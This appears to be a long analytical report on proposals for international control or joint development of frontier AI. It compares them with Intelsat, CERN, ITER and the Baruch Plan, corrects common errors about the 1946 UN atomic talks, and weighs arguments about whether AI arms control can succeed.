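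Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but he argues that a joint project would frighten China less than an American one. It would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret surprise attack, and the records that partners already shared about training runs could reassure outsiders. This argument is weaker under his own voting arrangements, because if the American government decides alone and holds the model, China has to trust that allies would learn of a planned attack and object in time. MacAskill's founder rule would protect China somewhat better, if the United States obeyed it.

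In Belfield's ranking, an allied project beats private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but comes last on feasibility.

### Satellites, weapons and the race with China

Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter much more militarily than communications satellites, which could make the United States less willing to share it. It replies that Intelsat succeeded even though satellites also had military uses, and that a small club of close allies could manage the secrets. But in the 1960s the armed forces built separate classified systems, and the 1964 agreement excluded rocket technology from the exchange. A general-purpose AI model is harder to divide because the same system that writes commercial software may also plan cyberattacks. Forethought suggests that AI itself might help monitor members for military misuse, though it calls this far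 from certain.

The promise to renegotiate is also riskier for the allies than it was with Intelsat. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait. MacAskill's draft treaty promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States might no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory chips. Forethought concedes that the Americans may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if they expect their dominance to grow. It does not settle whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

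The allies have more bargaining power before AGI than Europe had in 1964. They could withhold chip-making machines, close their markets or bar their citizens from working on American projects. MacAskill admits that such threats look far-fetched today, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe AI is about to improve itself very quickly. He thinks an international project is more likely in that situation, but that the situation itself is less likely than the alternative. Forethought adds that stronger allies may hold out for better terms, which would slow the talks.

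A club without China could also speed up the race. The project would deliberately outspend companies on training, and its members would deny chips to countries that refused its terms. MacAskill would accept AGI arriving earlier if its developer were free to stop, but the developer would have that freedom only with a large lead. If China were close behind, the members would have larger data centres but little freedom to pause, and China would have a stronger reason to hurry.

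His answer is to disadvantage countries that stay out and reward those that cooperate. The rewards may be too small for a great power. If every country were in good standing, China's share of the reserved 10 per cent would be about 0.9 per cent of the project. In return, it would have to stop its largest training runs, and the founders would largely decide whether it remained in good standing. Soviet leaders rejected much the same position in 1946, when they expected an American majority to run the Atomic Development Authority.

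MacAskill calls an international project his tentative first choice among feasible options, but he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. He also regrets that his founding group would leave most of the world's population with little say. According to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI systems will speed up their own development only modestly, and to the possibility that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for putting AGI under a single project.

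## Could CERN or ITER serve as a model for joint AI development?

MacAskill's project would stop its members from training frontier models anywhere else. Members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, share the cost of very expensive machines but stay free to do the same research at home.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" range from a safety institute to a European competitor to OpenAI. MAGIC also borrows from CERN but would ban everyone else's research, which CERN never did.

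### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN in the early 1950s, and it had 25 members in 2025. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) limits the laboratory to fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available.

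Each CERN member state has one vote. A simple majority decides ordinary matters, while a major new programme needs two-thirds of all members. Contributions depend on average national income over three years, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as the smallest member. A state that falls more than two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. A country that joins late must help pay for what the others have already built, which discourages states from waiting for others to pay.

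CERN's members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. A member can withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Under the convention, CERN must also avoid duplicating work that members' own laboratories are doing. The 1946 plans would instead have required national laboratories to leave dangerous research to the Atomic Development Authority.

Rolf Heuer, a former Director-General of CERN, credited its commitments to fundamental research and open publication with keeping the collaboration peaceful, according to a CERN article. A laboratory that built frontier AI would find it hard to keep either commitment.

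### How ITER works

ITER grew out of a proposal Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan at their 1985 Geneva summit. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. The final agreement, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has seven members: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

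Europe pays 45.6 per cent of ITER's construction costs, and the other six members pay about 9.1 per cent each. According to Nuclear Engineering International, members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings instead of money. Governments can therefore spend most of their share on their own industries, which also learn how to make the parts.

The members must agree unanimously on the total budget, the division of costs, the Director-General and any new member. On most other matters they seek consensus and, if that fails, hold a vote weighted by each member's contribution.

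A member that invents something while working on ITER keeps the patent, but it must give the other members a free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them commercial licences for fusion on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else. These rules largely exclude trade secrets that a supplier already had. ITER can use those secrets to build and run the reactor, but the supplier's government only has to make its best efforts to license the secrets or sell the parts to other members.

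Members may use what they receive from the project only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement explicitly lets them use technology they develop independently as they like. It creates no inspectorate, and disputes go to arbitration only if the parties agree.

### ITER's delays and costs

ITER is many years late, as its successive schedules show. The first two schedules come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, and the later ones from Nuclear Engineering International and slides by ITER official Alain Becoulet. The final column gives the start date for work with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen ITER is meant to fuse.

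| Schedule | First operation | Deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| Before the 2024 revision | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 revision | 2034 | 2039 |

The 2034 date is for the start of substantial research with a more complete machine, while the earlier dates were for a brief first test, so they are not strictly comparable. Becoulet blames late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Contributions in kind probably made the late deliveries and poor quality worse, because factories on different continents had to make parts that fitted together to within millimetres, and ITER could not simply switch to another supplier.

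*Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026), citing the EU's auditors, reports that the 2024 revision raised Europe's estimated contribution by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, puts the additional cost for the whole project at €5 billion. Europe pays less than half of the project's total cost, so the two figures must measure different things.

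Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the project's planned end has moved from 2042 to 2059. The ITER agreement expires in 2042, and the members can extend it by at most ten years, to 2052. To finish in 2059, they would have to amend or replace the treaty, and all seven would have to ratify an amendment.

Recent progress has been better. In November 2025 the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and had spent less than planned, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). Engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections almost six months early, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July. The seventh followed in late November (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)).

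A thirteen-year delay is tolerable in fusion because every other programme is also slow, but a joint AI project that slipped by even two years would be working on systems that companies had already surpassed.

### Proposals for safety research and access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. The project would bring together leading researchers to study how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. It would give them large amounts of compute and negotiate access to companies' models. Companies may spend too little on this research because everyone benefits from it. The project would publish its safety findings but could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members, which would give governments a reason to join.

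Ho and colleagues expect two main difficulties. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the systems, where their work may be most useful, though dual appointments could help. Companies may also refuse access to their models because visiting researchers could copy them or learn how to reproduce them. Testing a model for dangerous abilities avoids this risk because outsiders can do it without a copy. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need a copy, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough.

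The same paper proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative to bring advanced AI to countries that the market serves badly. Governments and companies would run it together, and it could buy existing systems or develop its own. Ho and colleagues name several precedents, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Atomic Development Authority. The Collaborative resembles the Authority only loosely, because it would work alongside private developers and have no exclusive rights.

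The closest UN proposals also concern access. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund and a network of training centres to help poorer countries obtain compute, data and skills, but it did not recommend a joint frontier laboratory.

### Europe's "CERN for AI"

Europeans have taken the idea furthest. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). That September the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, offered a more detailed plan in *CERN for AI*. The proposed laboratory would try several approaches to making AI trustworthy and would need €30–35 billion over three years to compete with the leading companies on compute.

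In their report, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues called for a single European effort to develop world-class models. Their plan combined safety with competitiveness, but a laboratory that must keep up with American companies will face some of the same pressure to hurry. It would also be less open than CERN, since the International Center for Future Generations, in a press release, promises openness only where it is responsible. Several of the same researchers followed up with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025).

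The projected cost of such a laboratory rose quickly. In 2023, Ho and colleagues illustrated the expense of staying at the frontier with a $5 billion, four-year plan by the AI company Anthropic. The European plan of 2024 called for at least €10 billion a year.

No government has funded this plan in full, but the EU has funded parts of it. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU money for a partnership called InvestAI. Reddel called the sum very promising, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Kimmo Koski, who heads a Finnish computing centre, wanted more thought about what the extra compute would achieve, and advised the EU to build on its existing supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC.

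In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). These would provide compute, which might be compared to CERN's accelerators, but they wouldn't by themselves create a common research programme. The Commission had also launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot scheme to give scientists shared access to AI resources, in November 2025.

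The nearest thing to a joint frontier laboratory is the European Future AI Lab, which European countries have agreed to set up with private partners. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). That is about 3 per cent of the budget that Pataki and colleagues thought necessary, although this initial funding may grow. The laboratory is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI.

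Private money is uncertain. By the end of 2024, EuroHPC had raised only 0.3 per cent of the €900 million it wanted from private partners for 2021–27, according to Science|Business. Companies may be more willing to fund data centres for commercial AI than public supercomputers, but the record is discouraging for a European plan that relies on private money.

### Pooling without prohibition

The 1946 plans combined joint research with a ban on dangerous national work. CERN and ITER involve joint research but no such ban, so they needed no inspectors to search for secret laboratories and no agreement on how to punish a great power.

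Laboratories like CERN and ITER appeal to people who think governments will never accept control of the kind Baruch proposed, because a few willing countries can found one and let others join later. The Baruch Plan could not have worked without the Soviet Union, but an AI safety laboratory would still produce useful results without China, though it would have fewer researchers and less influence. Rendall and colleagues prefer joint safety research partly for this reason.

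For the same reason, pooling cannot stop a race outside the project. European countries have pooled particle physics research at CERN for more than seventy years, but they still compete with countries outside Europe. CERN hopes to build a 91-kilometre collider for about 15 billion Swiss francs, and China is considering a similar machine. A CERN brochure quotes Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warning that Europe could lose its leadership in the field if China were to "win this race".

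Fusion is a clearer case because the competitors are members of ITER. On 2 December 2026, with ITER still unfinished, the European Commission published a strategy to help companies build the EU's first commercial fusion plants. Feore describes the strategy as part of a race for a global market that could be worth €2 trillion. ITER's intellectual property rules are even written on the assumption that members will compete, since they set out how one member may license an invention commercially to another.

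Ho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. They include a table of the problems that each function of an international institution could address. In it, they judge that joint safety research would not manage geopolitical risks, that joint development of frontier AI might, and that monitoring states' compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would. They suggest that a strong neutral laboratory could reduce the pressure to race by making it less dangerous for a country to fall behind. This would work only if the laboratory stayed close to the frontier and countries trusted it to share what it built.

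A regional laboratory such as the European Future AI Lab might make the race worse by adding another frontier developer, even if a careful one. Joint safety research could also backfire if it encouraged developers to deploy their systems too early, the danger that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe identified. Pooled research is therefore most likely to reduce risk if something else, such as regulation, already limits how fast developers can move.

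### Why rivals built ITER together

ITER is still remarkable because the United States, Russia and China are building a reactor together under a treaty that binds all three. The ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) records that the members again resolved to continue in June 2026.

The most important reason governments could cooperate on ITER is that a fusion reactor offered no quick military advantage. By 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had declassified their research on confining fusion fuel with magnets, so scientists had exchanged results for decades before governments negotiated the ITER treaty. The commercial reward was also distant. ITER is an experiment to show that fusion power is feasible, and it will not sell electricity.

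ITER's technology has some connection with weapons, since tritium can increase the power of a nuclear bomb. The treaty therefore forbids members to pass on the project's technology for weapons or other non-peaceful uses, and it doesn't require any transfer that would breach national export controls. This meant members could join without giving up their most sensitive technology.

ITER also offered its members generous terms. Each member pays for part of the reactor and receives research rights to all the inventions made for it. The budget requires unanimous approval, so no government can be outvoted on it. When Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, Europe won the site but compensated Japan. A European Commission paper lists the concessions, which included support for a Japanese Director-General, extra staff posts and the transfer of work worth about 10 per cent of construction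 costs to Japanese suppliers.

ITER is also hard to leave. A member other than Europe can withdraw only after the agreement has been in force for ten years, and must still pay its share of construction. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. This helps to explain why Russia was still a member in September 2026, despite EU sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the dilemma for the EU, which still relies on Russian expertise and technology. Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* reports that three members of the European Parliament asked in May 2025 how the Commission planned to end Russia's participation. CERN, where Russia had never been a full member, ended its cooperation agreement with the country in November 2024.

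### Would this work for a military technology?

Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. A general-purpose model has military uses whatever its developers intend, so an AI laboratory could not simply exclude military work, as CERN does. Publishing all its results would make them available to governments and criminals.

ITER's exemption for export controls would be especially awkward in an AI treaty. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and would probably insist on the same exemption. China would then be joining a project to share AI while the United States withheld the most important equipment. Without the exemption, the United States would have to supply a rival with technology that it now considers too dangerous to sell.

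Members would also have less incentive to stay in a joint AI project than in ITER. Much of ITER's value lies in one large machine, and a member that left today could not take a working reactor with it. If a joint AI project trained a powerful model, a member with a copy could leave and use it at once. The project could guard the model closely, but members would then have to trust whoever controlled the building where it was kept, much as in MacAskill's plan. A promise of peaceful use would be hard to check once several governments had copies.

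Joint safety research avoids some of these problems because rivals could do useful work without sharing their best models. They could agree on tests for dangerous behaviour, compare results and study older or openly released systems. American and Chinese researchers could do much of this without moving restricted chips. Either government would be less willing to share a safety method the more it depended on the newest models. Ding found the same pattern with complex nuclear safety technologies during the Cold War.

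## What do writers on AI get wrong about the Baruch Plan?

The Baruch Plan never became an institution, so it has no treaty to look up, as CERN, ITER and Intelsat do. Writers on AI have to reconstruct it from a speech, a report and the records of unfinished talks. Many do so in a paragraph or less, and some of what they write is wrong. Some of the mistakes exaggerate what the United States offered, while others make the plan look milder or less fair than it was.

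| Statement | Where it appears | The record |
|---|---|---|
| The final vote of December 1946 took place in the Security Council | Zaidi and Dafoe | The UNAEC voted, 10 to 0 with two abstentions |
| The Soviet Union shot the plan down in the Security Council | Signore Galilei | It abstained in the UNAEC in 1946 and vetoed a later version in the Council in 1948 |
| The plan proposed complete American nuclear disarmament | ControlAI | It did, but only once controls and penalties were in force |
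| States and companies would keep all nuclear energy activities | *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* | The Authority would run the dangerous plants |
| Baruch moved mining and refining to private industry | Zaidi and Dafoe | He left the form of control open |
| Eleven states would govern the Authority | Guerreschi | Baruch's speech described no governing body |
| Control would extend to all weapons | Guerreschi | Baruch only hoped that other weapons would follow |

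### Did the Soviet Union veto the plan?

Signore Galilei writes that America's biggest rival "shoots the proposal down in the UN security council". Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar mistake in a much more careful account. They give the correct figures for the December 1946 vote but wrongly place it in the Security Council, and add that people understood the two abstentions as an effective veto.

The vote took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), where no member had a veto. According to the commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), a majority of members decided every question, so the Soviet and Polish abstentions had no legal effect. *The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook, records that the UNAEC adopted its report on 30 December and submitted it to the Council on the 31st, which may be why some histories give the later date. When the Council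 discussed the report, it unanimously asked the UNAEC in March 1947 to keep working, rather than rejecting the plan.

The Soviet Union did cast a veto, but almost eighteen months after the UNAEC vote of 1946. On 22 June 1948 the Security Council voted 9 to 2 for an American resolution approving the plan that the UNAEC majority had developed from Baruch's. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet vote was a veto. In a telegram that month, the US State Department had told its delegation to adjourn the debate in the "unlikely event" that the Soviet Union voted in favour. If there was a veto, another member should propose just sending the UNAEC's reports to the General Assembly, which the Americans would call a procedural matter that nobody could veto. The proposal to send the reports passed. A writer who says that the Soviet Union vetoed international control in the Security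 Council is therefore correct only if referring to the 1948 vote.

The phrase "effective veto" is easier to defend, because the Authority could not have controlled Soviet uranium without Soviet consent, whichever body voted. The slip hardly affects the lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw, but readers could take it to mean that different voting rules in the Council would have saved the plan.

Guerreschi told a 2024 meeting that the plan "failed to pass the veto of each of the 5" permanent members, although the United States, Britain, France and China had all voted for it in the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). For AI, his campaign proposes a constituent assembly that would draft a charter by majority vote.

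But the UNAEC already worked by majority vote. Its members outvoted the Soviet Union, finished their report and had written two more by mid-1948. The Soviet Union refused to accept them. Guerreschi's assembly would differ from the UNAEC, since every state could take part and the delegates would produce a charter for ratification, whereas the UNAEC's twelve members could only make recommendations to the Security Council. He would need to show that these differences could win over a reluctant great power, because majority drafting did not win over the Soviet Union in 1946.

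### Who would have disarmed first?

ControlAI writes that the plan "proposed the complete nuclear disarmament of the US" and a ban on nuclear weapons for everyone. This is true but omits the sequence. Under Baruch's plan, the US would disarm only after controls and punishments were in place. A short history by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), which is not about AI, includes the condition that the Authority must first be able to ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

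It was the Soviet Union that proposed disarming before establishing controls. A reader who knows only ControlAI's summary might think the leading country offered to give up its advantage and its rival refused. This would make the American offer look more generous, and the prospects for any AI treaty worse, than the record supports. A country that halted its own frontier AI development before signing a treaty, as Miotti and Wasil recommended in 2023, would be offering more than the United States did in 1946.

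Signore Galilei gets the order of the steps right but calls the American commitment a "pinky promise". Baruch wanted the Authority's charter either to fix the stages of the transition or to set out how to move from one to the next. The treaty would also have set the terms for disposing of the bombs. American disarmament would therefore have been a legal obligation, though it had no date and depended on controls becoming "fully effective", and governments could have argued for years about whether they were.

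Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets before the United States gave up anything. In the speech, as published by Atomic Archive, Baruch listed getting complete information on world supplies of uranium and thorium as one of the Authority's "earliest purposes". The survey would have covered American deposits too. The United Nations yearbook records that in October 1946 the Soviet delegate himself called for a worldwide report on uranium deposits. He may not have meant to let foreign geologists into the country, but his proposal shows that the Soviet Union did not object to every exchange of such information.

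The complaint about fairness still holds after this correction. The United States would have kept its bombs during the survey, and could have left the scheme early without losing much. An AI treaty that began with a register of chips and data centres could face the same complaint if the leading country kept its best models while every country declared its hardware. But the plan's survey is a precedent for a register that covers all countries, including the leader.

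### Was the Authority an inspection agency?

People who know the IAEA may imagine the Atomic Development Authority as an earlier version of it, and *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* encourages this. Guerreschi first says the Authority would have strictly controlled all dangerous facilities, but later says that states and their private enterprises would have kept "all nuclear energy activities and control". He also describes national programmes building power plants under the Authority's licence and supervision.

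That is roughly right for the safer power stations, which Baruch was willing to license "to some extent", but the Authority would have managed the dangerous plants itself.

The Soviet proposal of June 1947, described in the United Nations yearbook, looks much more like the IAEA than the Baruch Plan does. Inspectors from an International Control Commission would check the accounts of mines and plants that remained in national hands, weigh and analyse the materials, and investigate suspected violations. The commission could recommend action against violators to the Security Council, where the great powers would keep their vetoes.

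The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence against an IAEA for AI, because the American-led majority wanted stronger controls than inspectors visiting national plants, while the Soviet Union proposed something close to such inspections. Supporters of an IAEA for AI cannot claim too much from this either, since the majority considered the Soviet plan inadequate and nobody tested how freely the inspectors could have worked.

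Confusion about inspection also appears in histories that aren't about AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Baruch with adding mandatory inspection to the plan, but the consultants' March report had already included it.

ControlAI also understates, in a different way, what states would have handed over. It argues that giving up sovereignty under arms control is "largely symbolic", so AI agreements should make the step less politically damaging. But the Baruch Plan would have put governments' most dangerous plants under international management, and a comparable AI scheme would take over large data centres or the supply of chips. Presenting such a treaty more gently might help a government win support for it at home, but the government would still have to surrender just as much.

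### Did Baruch hand the mines to private industry?

Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry. They cite his speech, but it does not support this claim. Baruch left the form of control open, but he called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan".

Baruch did not assign mining to private companies. The claim that he did probably comes from his request for little interference with existing private arrangements, but he wanted this only after the Authority had a thorough plan for control. Private companies could have kept some mines under his proposal, which the March report would not have allowed.

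Zaidi and Dafoe also say that the Baruch Plan differed from the March plan in having the Authority own or manage only potentially dangerous activities. The March plan had the same limit. In the covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee praised the consultants for concentrating in the agency "only the activities which it is essential to control". The two plans did differ on mines, because the consultants counted all uranium and thorium mining as dangerous.

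A writer might cite Baruch to support leaving chip factories with companies such as TSMC under an international body's supervision. His speech is compatible with that arrangement but does not recommend it. Critics of the 1946 plan also cannot use the speech to show that the plan was a gift to American mining companies.

### Who would have governed the Authority, and what would it have covered?

Guerreschi describes the plan in more detail than most campaigners do, but some of the detail is not in Baruch's speech. In both his 2024 texts, eleven states govern the Authority: the five permanent members of the Security Council and six others elected by the General Assembly. He adds that this body would have had no veto, and he writes in the essay that it gave a few states extra voting weight.

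Baruch did not propose a board, voting rules or voting weights. Delegations' working papers may have suggested a board, but the UNAEC's December 1946 report still listed organisation, financing and staffing among the questions the commission had yet to study. The report did recommend that the great powers' veto have no bearing on the Authority's work, so Guerreschi is right about that.

Guerreschi's eleven states closely match the membership of the UNAEC, which consisted of the Security Council's members plus Canada. The Soviet proposal of 1947 would have given its control commission the same membership as the UNAEC. He may have confused the Authority with one of these bodies.

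The mistake matters because he uses the supposed constitution as a precedent. He writes that weighted voting in an AI assembly would produce a balance of power "resembling that foreseen by the Baruch Plan". Baruch foresaw no such balance, so his plan cannot help the designers of an AI authority choose between equal votes, votes by population and votes by wealth. The UNAEC never got far enough to find out how hard that choice would be.

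Guerreschi also says that the Authority's control would eventually have covered all existing and future weapons, including biological and chemical ones. Baruch's plan gave the Authority no power over biological or chemical weapons, though he did mention them. He said that a country would need protection against them before giving up its "winning weapons", and that success with atomic weapons would make it "reasonable to hope" for control of others.

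The mandate of the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) was wider than Baruch's plan and included all major weapons of mass destruction. Yet by the end of 1946 the commission had worked "thus far exclusively" on atomic energy, which it considered most urgent. In February 1947 the Security Council created a separate commission for conventional arms. This history therefore supports starting an AI treaty with a narrow set of dangerous activities, and offers no model for a body that would control every powerful technology.

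According to *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, the Authority would also have stopped others from developing more destructive nuclear weapons and would not have pursued them itself. But Baruch, like the consultants, wanted the Authority to research atomic explosives. He did not propose that it build weapons, but this research would almost certainly have produced designs for more powerful ones.

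The Soviet delegate raised this problem in June 1947, when he asked why a body meant to prohibit atomic weapons should carry out research for destructive purposes. The American delegate replied that most delegations wanted the control agency to do only that kind of research and to leave peaceful research unrestricted. An international AI laboratory that studied dangerous systems to recognise them would have to answer the same question. Guerreschi's account of 1946 omits this difficulty.

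### One plan or two?

ControlAI and Guerreschi's essay both describe the Baruch Plan without mentioning the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Neither claims that the two were identical, but their readers will credit Baruch with ideas he took from the consultants who wrote the report, such as spreading the dangerous nuclear plants around the world.

The March report set out what a group of advisers thought would work, and Secretary of State Byrnes published it "not as a statement of policy" but as a basis for discussion. The plan Baruch presented in June was official American policy. A writer who wants to show that a government once formally offered to share control of a dangerous technology must therefore cite the June plan, including its demands on punishment and the veto.

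Treating the two plans as one also leads writers to misread the failure of the talks. Nobody asked the Soviet Union to vote on the March report, so their collapse does not prove that the report would have failed. But both plans called for international ownership and management, and the Soviet Union would still have objected to these if Baruch's penalties had been left out.

In his keynote, Guerreschi says that the American and Soviet plans came about mainly because scientists, led in the United States by Oppenheimer, foresaw how the technology would spread and grow. Scientists strongly influenced the March report, but Baruch then took over and changed it. Their control over the proposal weakened as it became government policy, which is relevant to AI researchers who hope for similar influence.

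Even writers who distinguish the Acheson-Lilienthal Report from the Baruch Plan make small errors about who wrote the report. Signore Galilei names Acheson and Lilienthal as its two main authors. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the two men jointly chaired a committee and that Oppenheimer led its consultants. But Lilienthal chaired the consultants and was not a member of Acheson's committee. Oppenheimer may have led the consultants intellectually, but most of them were industrial executives. The report is therefore a better precedent for scientists working with industry and government than for scientists acting alone.

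### Was the veto the only obstacle?

Guerreschi argues that the Security Council's existing veto prevented agreement. This is easy to confuse with another possible argument, that Baruch provoked the Soviet Union by trying to remove the veto for atomic violations. Neither explanation accounts for everything Gromyko said at the time.

In a cable sent home on the day of the UNAEC vote, the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) summarised his three main objections: that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should have come first.

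These disputes had changed little since the summer. In July the Australian chairman, Herbert Evatt, had listed three questions the members needed to settle: whether to outlaw atomic weapons separately or as part of a general control plan, what kind of controls to adopt, and how those controls should relate to the United Nations. The Australians told the December meeting that Gromyko was raising the same points. Only the question about the United Nations directly involved the veto.

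An AI treaty could therefore settle the dispute over the veto and still fail. The MIRI agreement would let the United States and China block most decisions, which answers one of Gromyko's objections. It would not by itself settle who has to stop first or how intrusive inspections can be.

Some writers also describe Baruch's demand as broader than it was. Signore Galilei writes that the plan would "sidestep any future Soviet veto" in the Council, and ControlAI writes that it would remove the veto on "atomic matters". Baruch demanded an end to the veto only on punishing violations. The UNAEC's report went somewhat further than his speech by also protecting the Authority's ordinary work from the veto.

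### How quickly did bombs become more powerful?

Guerreschi uses the history of the bomb to argue for urgency about AI. He says that by 1951 both superpowers were making bombs 3,000 times more destructive than the one dropped on Hiroshima. But Zaidi and Dafoe record that the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. In 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about the size he describes.

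He then compares this growth with AI, whose capabilities and investment he says have increased five to ten times a year. A 3,000-fold increase over the six years from 1945 to 1951 would be growth of about 3.8 times a year. Over the sixteen years to 1961, it would be only about 1.65 times a year. Given his figures for AI, the correction makes AI's growth look faster by comparison, which helps his case for urgency but weakens his claim that "the same exact scenario" is happening again. Either way, the comparison is loose because AI capability, unlike explosive power, has no standard unit.

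### Disagreements that the documents cannot settle

Whether the American offer was sincere is a matter of interpretation. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the consultants thought their plan could work, but that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They cite the historian Shane Maddock, who argues that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet Union was also seeking propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

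The telegram of June 1948 gives some support to the charge of propaganda, because it lists calling the world's attention to the Soviet refusal among the aims of the Security Council debate. By then the Americans expected a veto and were preparing for a public argument in the General Assembly, so the telegram is good evidence of what they wanted in 1948 but much weaker evidence of what Baruch wanted in 1946. Campaigners who present the plan as a selfless offer and critics who dismiss it as a trick are both choosing one reading of mixed evidence.

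Guerreschi calls the plan a "federal and democratic world government". Whether that label fits is partly a matter of definition, since the Authority would have held real power inside every member country. But he supports it by saying that the Authority would have had a virtual "monopoly on violence", which is inaccurate. Baruch proposed no army for the Authority, and states would have kept their armed forces and all their non-atomic weapons. The exaggeration may hurt the campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI, because many people who could accept an international body with power over a few dangerous activities would refuse a world government.

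## Does the failure of 1946 show that control of AI cannot be negotiated?

Whatever writers on AI get wrong about the details, the talks of 1946 did fail. A pessimist can turn that failure into a general argument:

1. The leading country will not give up its advantage until it is sure that no rival can build the same technology in secret.
2. A country that is behind will not open itself to inspection, or freeze its position, until the leader has given something up.
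3. An agreement has to take effect in some order, and no order satisfies both countries.
4. They can therefore agree only once they are roughly equal, if that ever happens.

The events of 1946 fit this argument well. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the world, yet it was asking to see both Soviet cards before it decided whether to go on playing.

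The Soviet Union would have made the less reversible concession, because a country can resume making bombs but cannot make a rival forget where its mines and factories are.

The claim that no order of steps can satisfy both sides is true only if each government refuses to take any risk. Governments that accept small risks can exchange small concessions. For example, both could declare a few data centres on the same day, then inspect each other's before declaring more. Zaidi and Dafoe call staging "fundamentally challenging" but not impossible, and say it is harder when the two sides disagree about how strong each of them is and how much each stage is worth.

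### Who says that agreement is impossible?

Writers who have studied 1946 closely tend to be cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that agreement on a workable scheme is difficult and that some obstacles may be insurmountable. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND consider a multilateral AI agreement unlikely for now. The most pessimistic writers rely on arguments other than the failure of 1946.

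One argument is that arms control fails whenever it matters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile governments would limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book was subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. This claim goes further than the argument from 1946 because, if it is right, even equally strong rivals could not agree on limits. In a separate paper on the AI race, the institute (2026) paraphrases Gray as saying that technology races are about politics, and describes American and Chinese aims for the world order as fundamentally at odds.

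In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that efforts to control AI are "doomed to fail". Building on their earlier article *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology belongs there if its civilian and military versions look alike and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Inspectors then cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work without seeing commercial and military secrets. They think nuclear technology avoided this problem because its uses were narrow, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learned little about a country's conventional forces.

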